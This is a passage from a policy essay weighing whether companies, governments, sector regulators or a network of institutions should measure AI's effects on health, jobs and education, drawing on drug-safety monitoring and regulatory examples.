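The common medical record would be the hardest part of Sentinel to reproduce. Sentinel works because insurers already record both the drug and the diagnosis for the same person. No such record connects a person's use of AI with her exam results, her job or her loneliness, and nobody should want a single database that does. But hospitals could record which AI tool a clinician used during each visit. Sentinel's members could then compare similar patients treated with and without the tool, and schools could make a similar comparison using AI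 tutors and test results.

### Four views on who should lead

President Trump and the signatories of the White House accord favour having companies measure their own systems' impact, with outside checks. This can start immediately, whereas the EU has postponed its monitoring duties and Illinois's audits won't begin until 2028. Companies understand their own systems and can fix a fault on the day they find it. An evaluator working beside the engineers may also notice things that a company would never put in a written reply to a regulator.

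But the companies choose who examines them, and they could end the arrangement if the results are embarrassing. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be low quality without well-designed incentives. One possible remedy comes from drug regulation, where company fees pay for much of the FDA's work in reviewing new drugs, but a company can't pick its reviewers. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the evaluators. That would make the checks more independent, but developers and their evaluators still wouldn't have the job, health and education records needed to measure AI's effects on society.

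Stein and colleagues would therefore give governments the lead. A government can require every company to supply the same figures, and it can link them to its own records and act on what it learns. It can also stay neutral between competitors, which makes it easier for companies to report their failures. Charities and universities have done much of the monitoring so far, but they can't do much more without access to companies' data.

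Changes in political priorities can disrupt measurement by governments. When the Trump administration replaced its predecessor's rules on federal agencies' use of AI in 2025, it kept the main duties to test systems before use, assess their impact and monitor them afterward, as Ho and colleagues describe. This is some evidence that measurement can continue after a change of government. But an executive order changed the wording of the Census Bureau's AI question in the middle of a series. A body that does this measurement needs legal protection for its methods and publication dates, and a budget that lasts more than a year.

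By contrast, the British government decided in 2023 to rely on existing regulators instead of creating a new one for AI. A health regulator already knows which outcomes matter to patients, and a financial regulator knows how a bank can fail. They can start measuring under existing laws, as Ho and colleagues recommend for US agencies. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, already monitors how reliably payment services such as Visa stay available. Asking banks how often AI failures had interrupted their services would be a modest step.

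Having each regulator measure AI in its own field works well for AI that people use for a single purpose, but badly for a general chatbot, which a teenager might use for homework, medical advice and company. No regulator is responsible for all of these uses, and some may have no regulator. If ten regulators each asked OpenAI for figures in a different format, the company would have a lot of extra work and nobody could add up the results. Many regulators would also struggle to hire people who understand the technology.

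A network would divide the work according to what each institution can do. Ho and colleagues envisage roles for researchers, funders, governments and private companies. No single body would need all the data, skills and powers, and a mistake by one is more likely to be caught when another checks it. But each institution may assume that another is dealing with a problem. In the Australian Medicare case, OpenAI's warning took eight days to reach the prime minister's office even after staff had read it. A network needs to make one body responsible for each question and give it the power to demand the data.

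That body can differ from question to question. In healthcare, the regulator could lead. Developers would supply the dates of model changes, hospitals would record which visits involved AI and how patients fared, and university researchers would analyse the results under a plan published in advance. The regulator could then restrict a tool that harmed patients. Employment has no equivalent regulator, so a statistical office would be the better choice. If it could require AI companies to say which firms had bought their products and when, it could link those records to payrolls. Researchers could then repeat the study of Copilot and junior hiring without depending on the goodwill of the company that sells Copilot.
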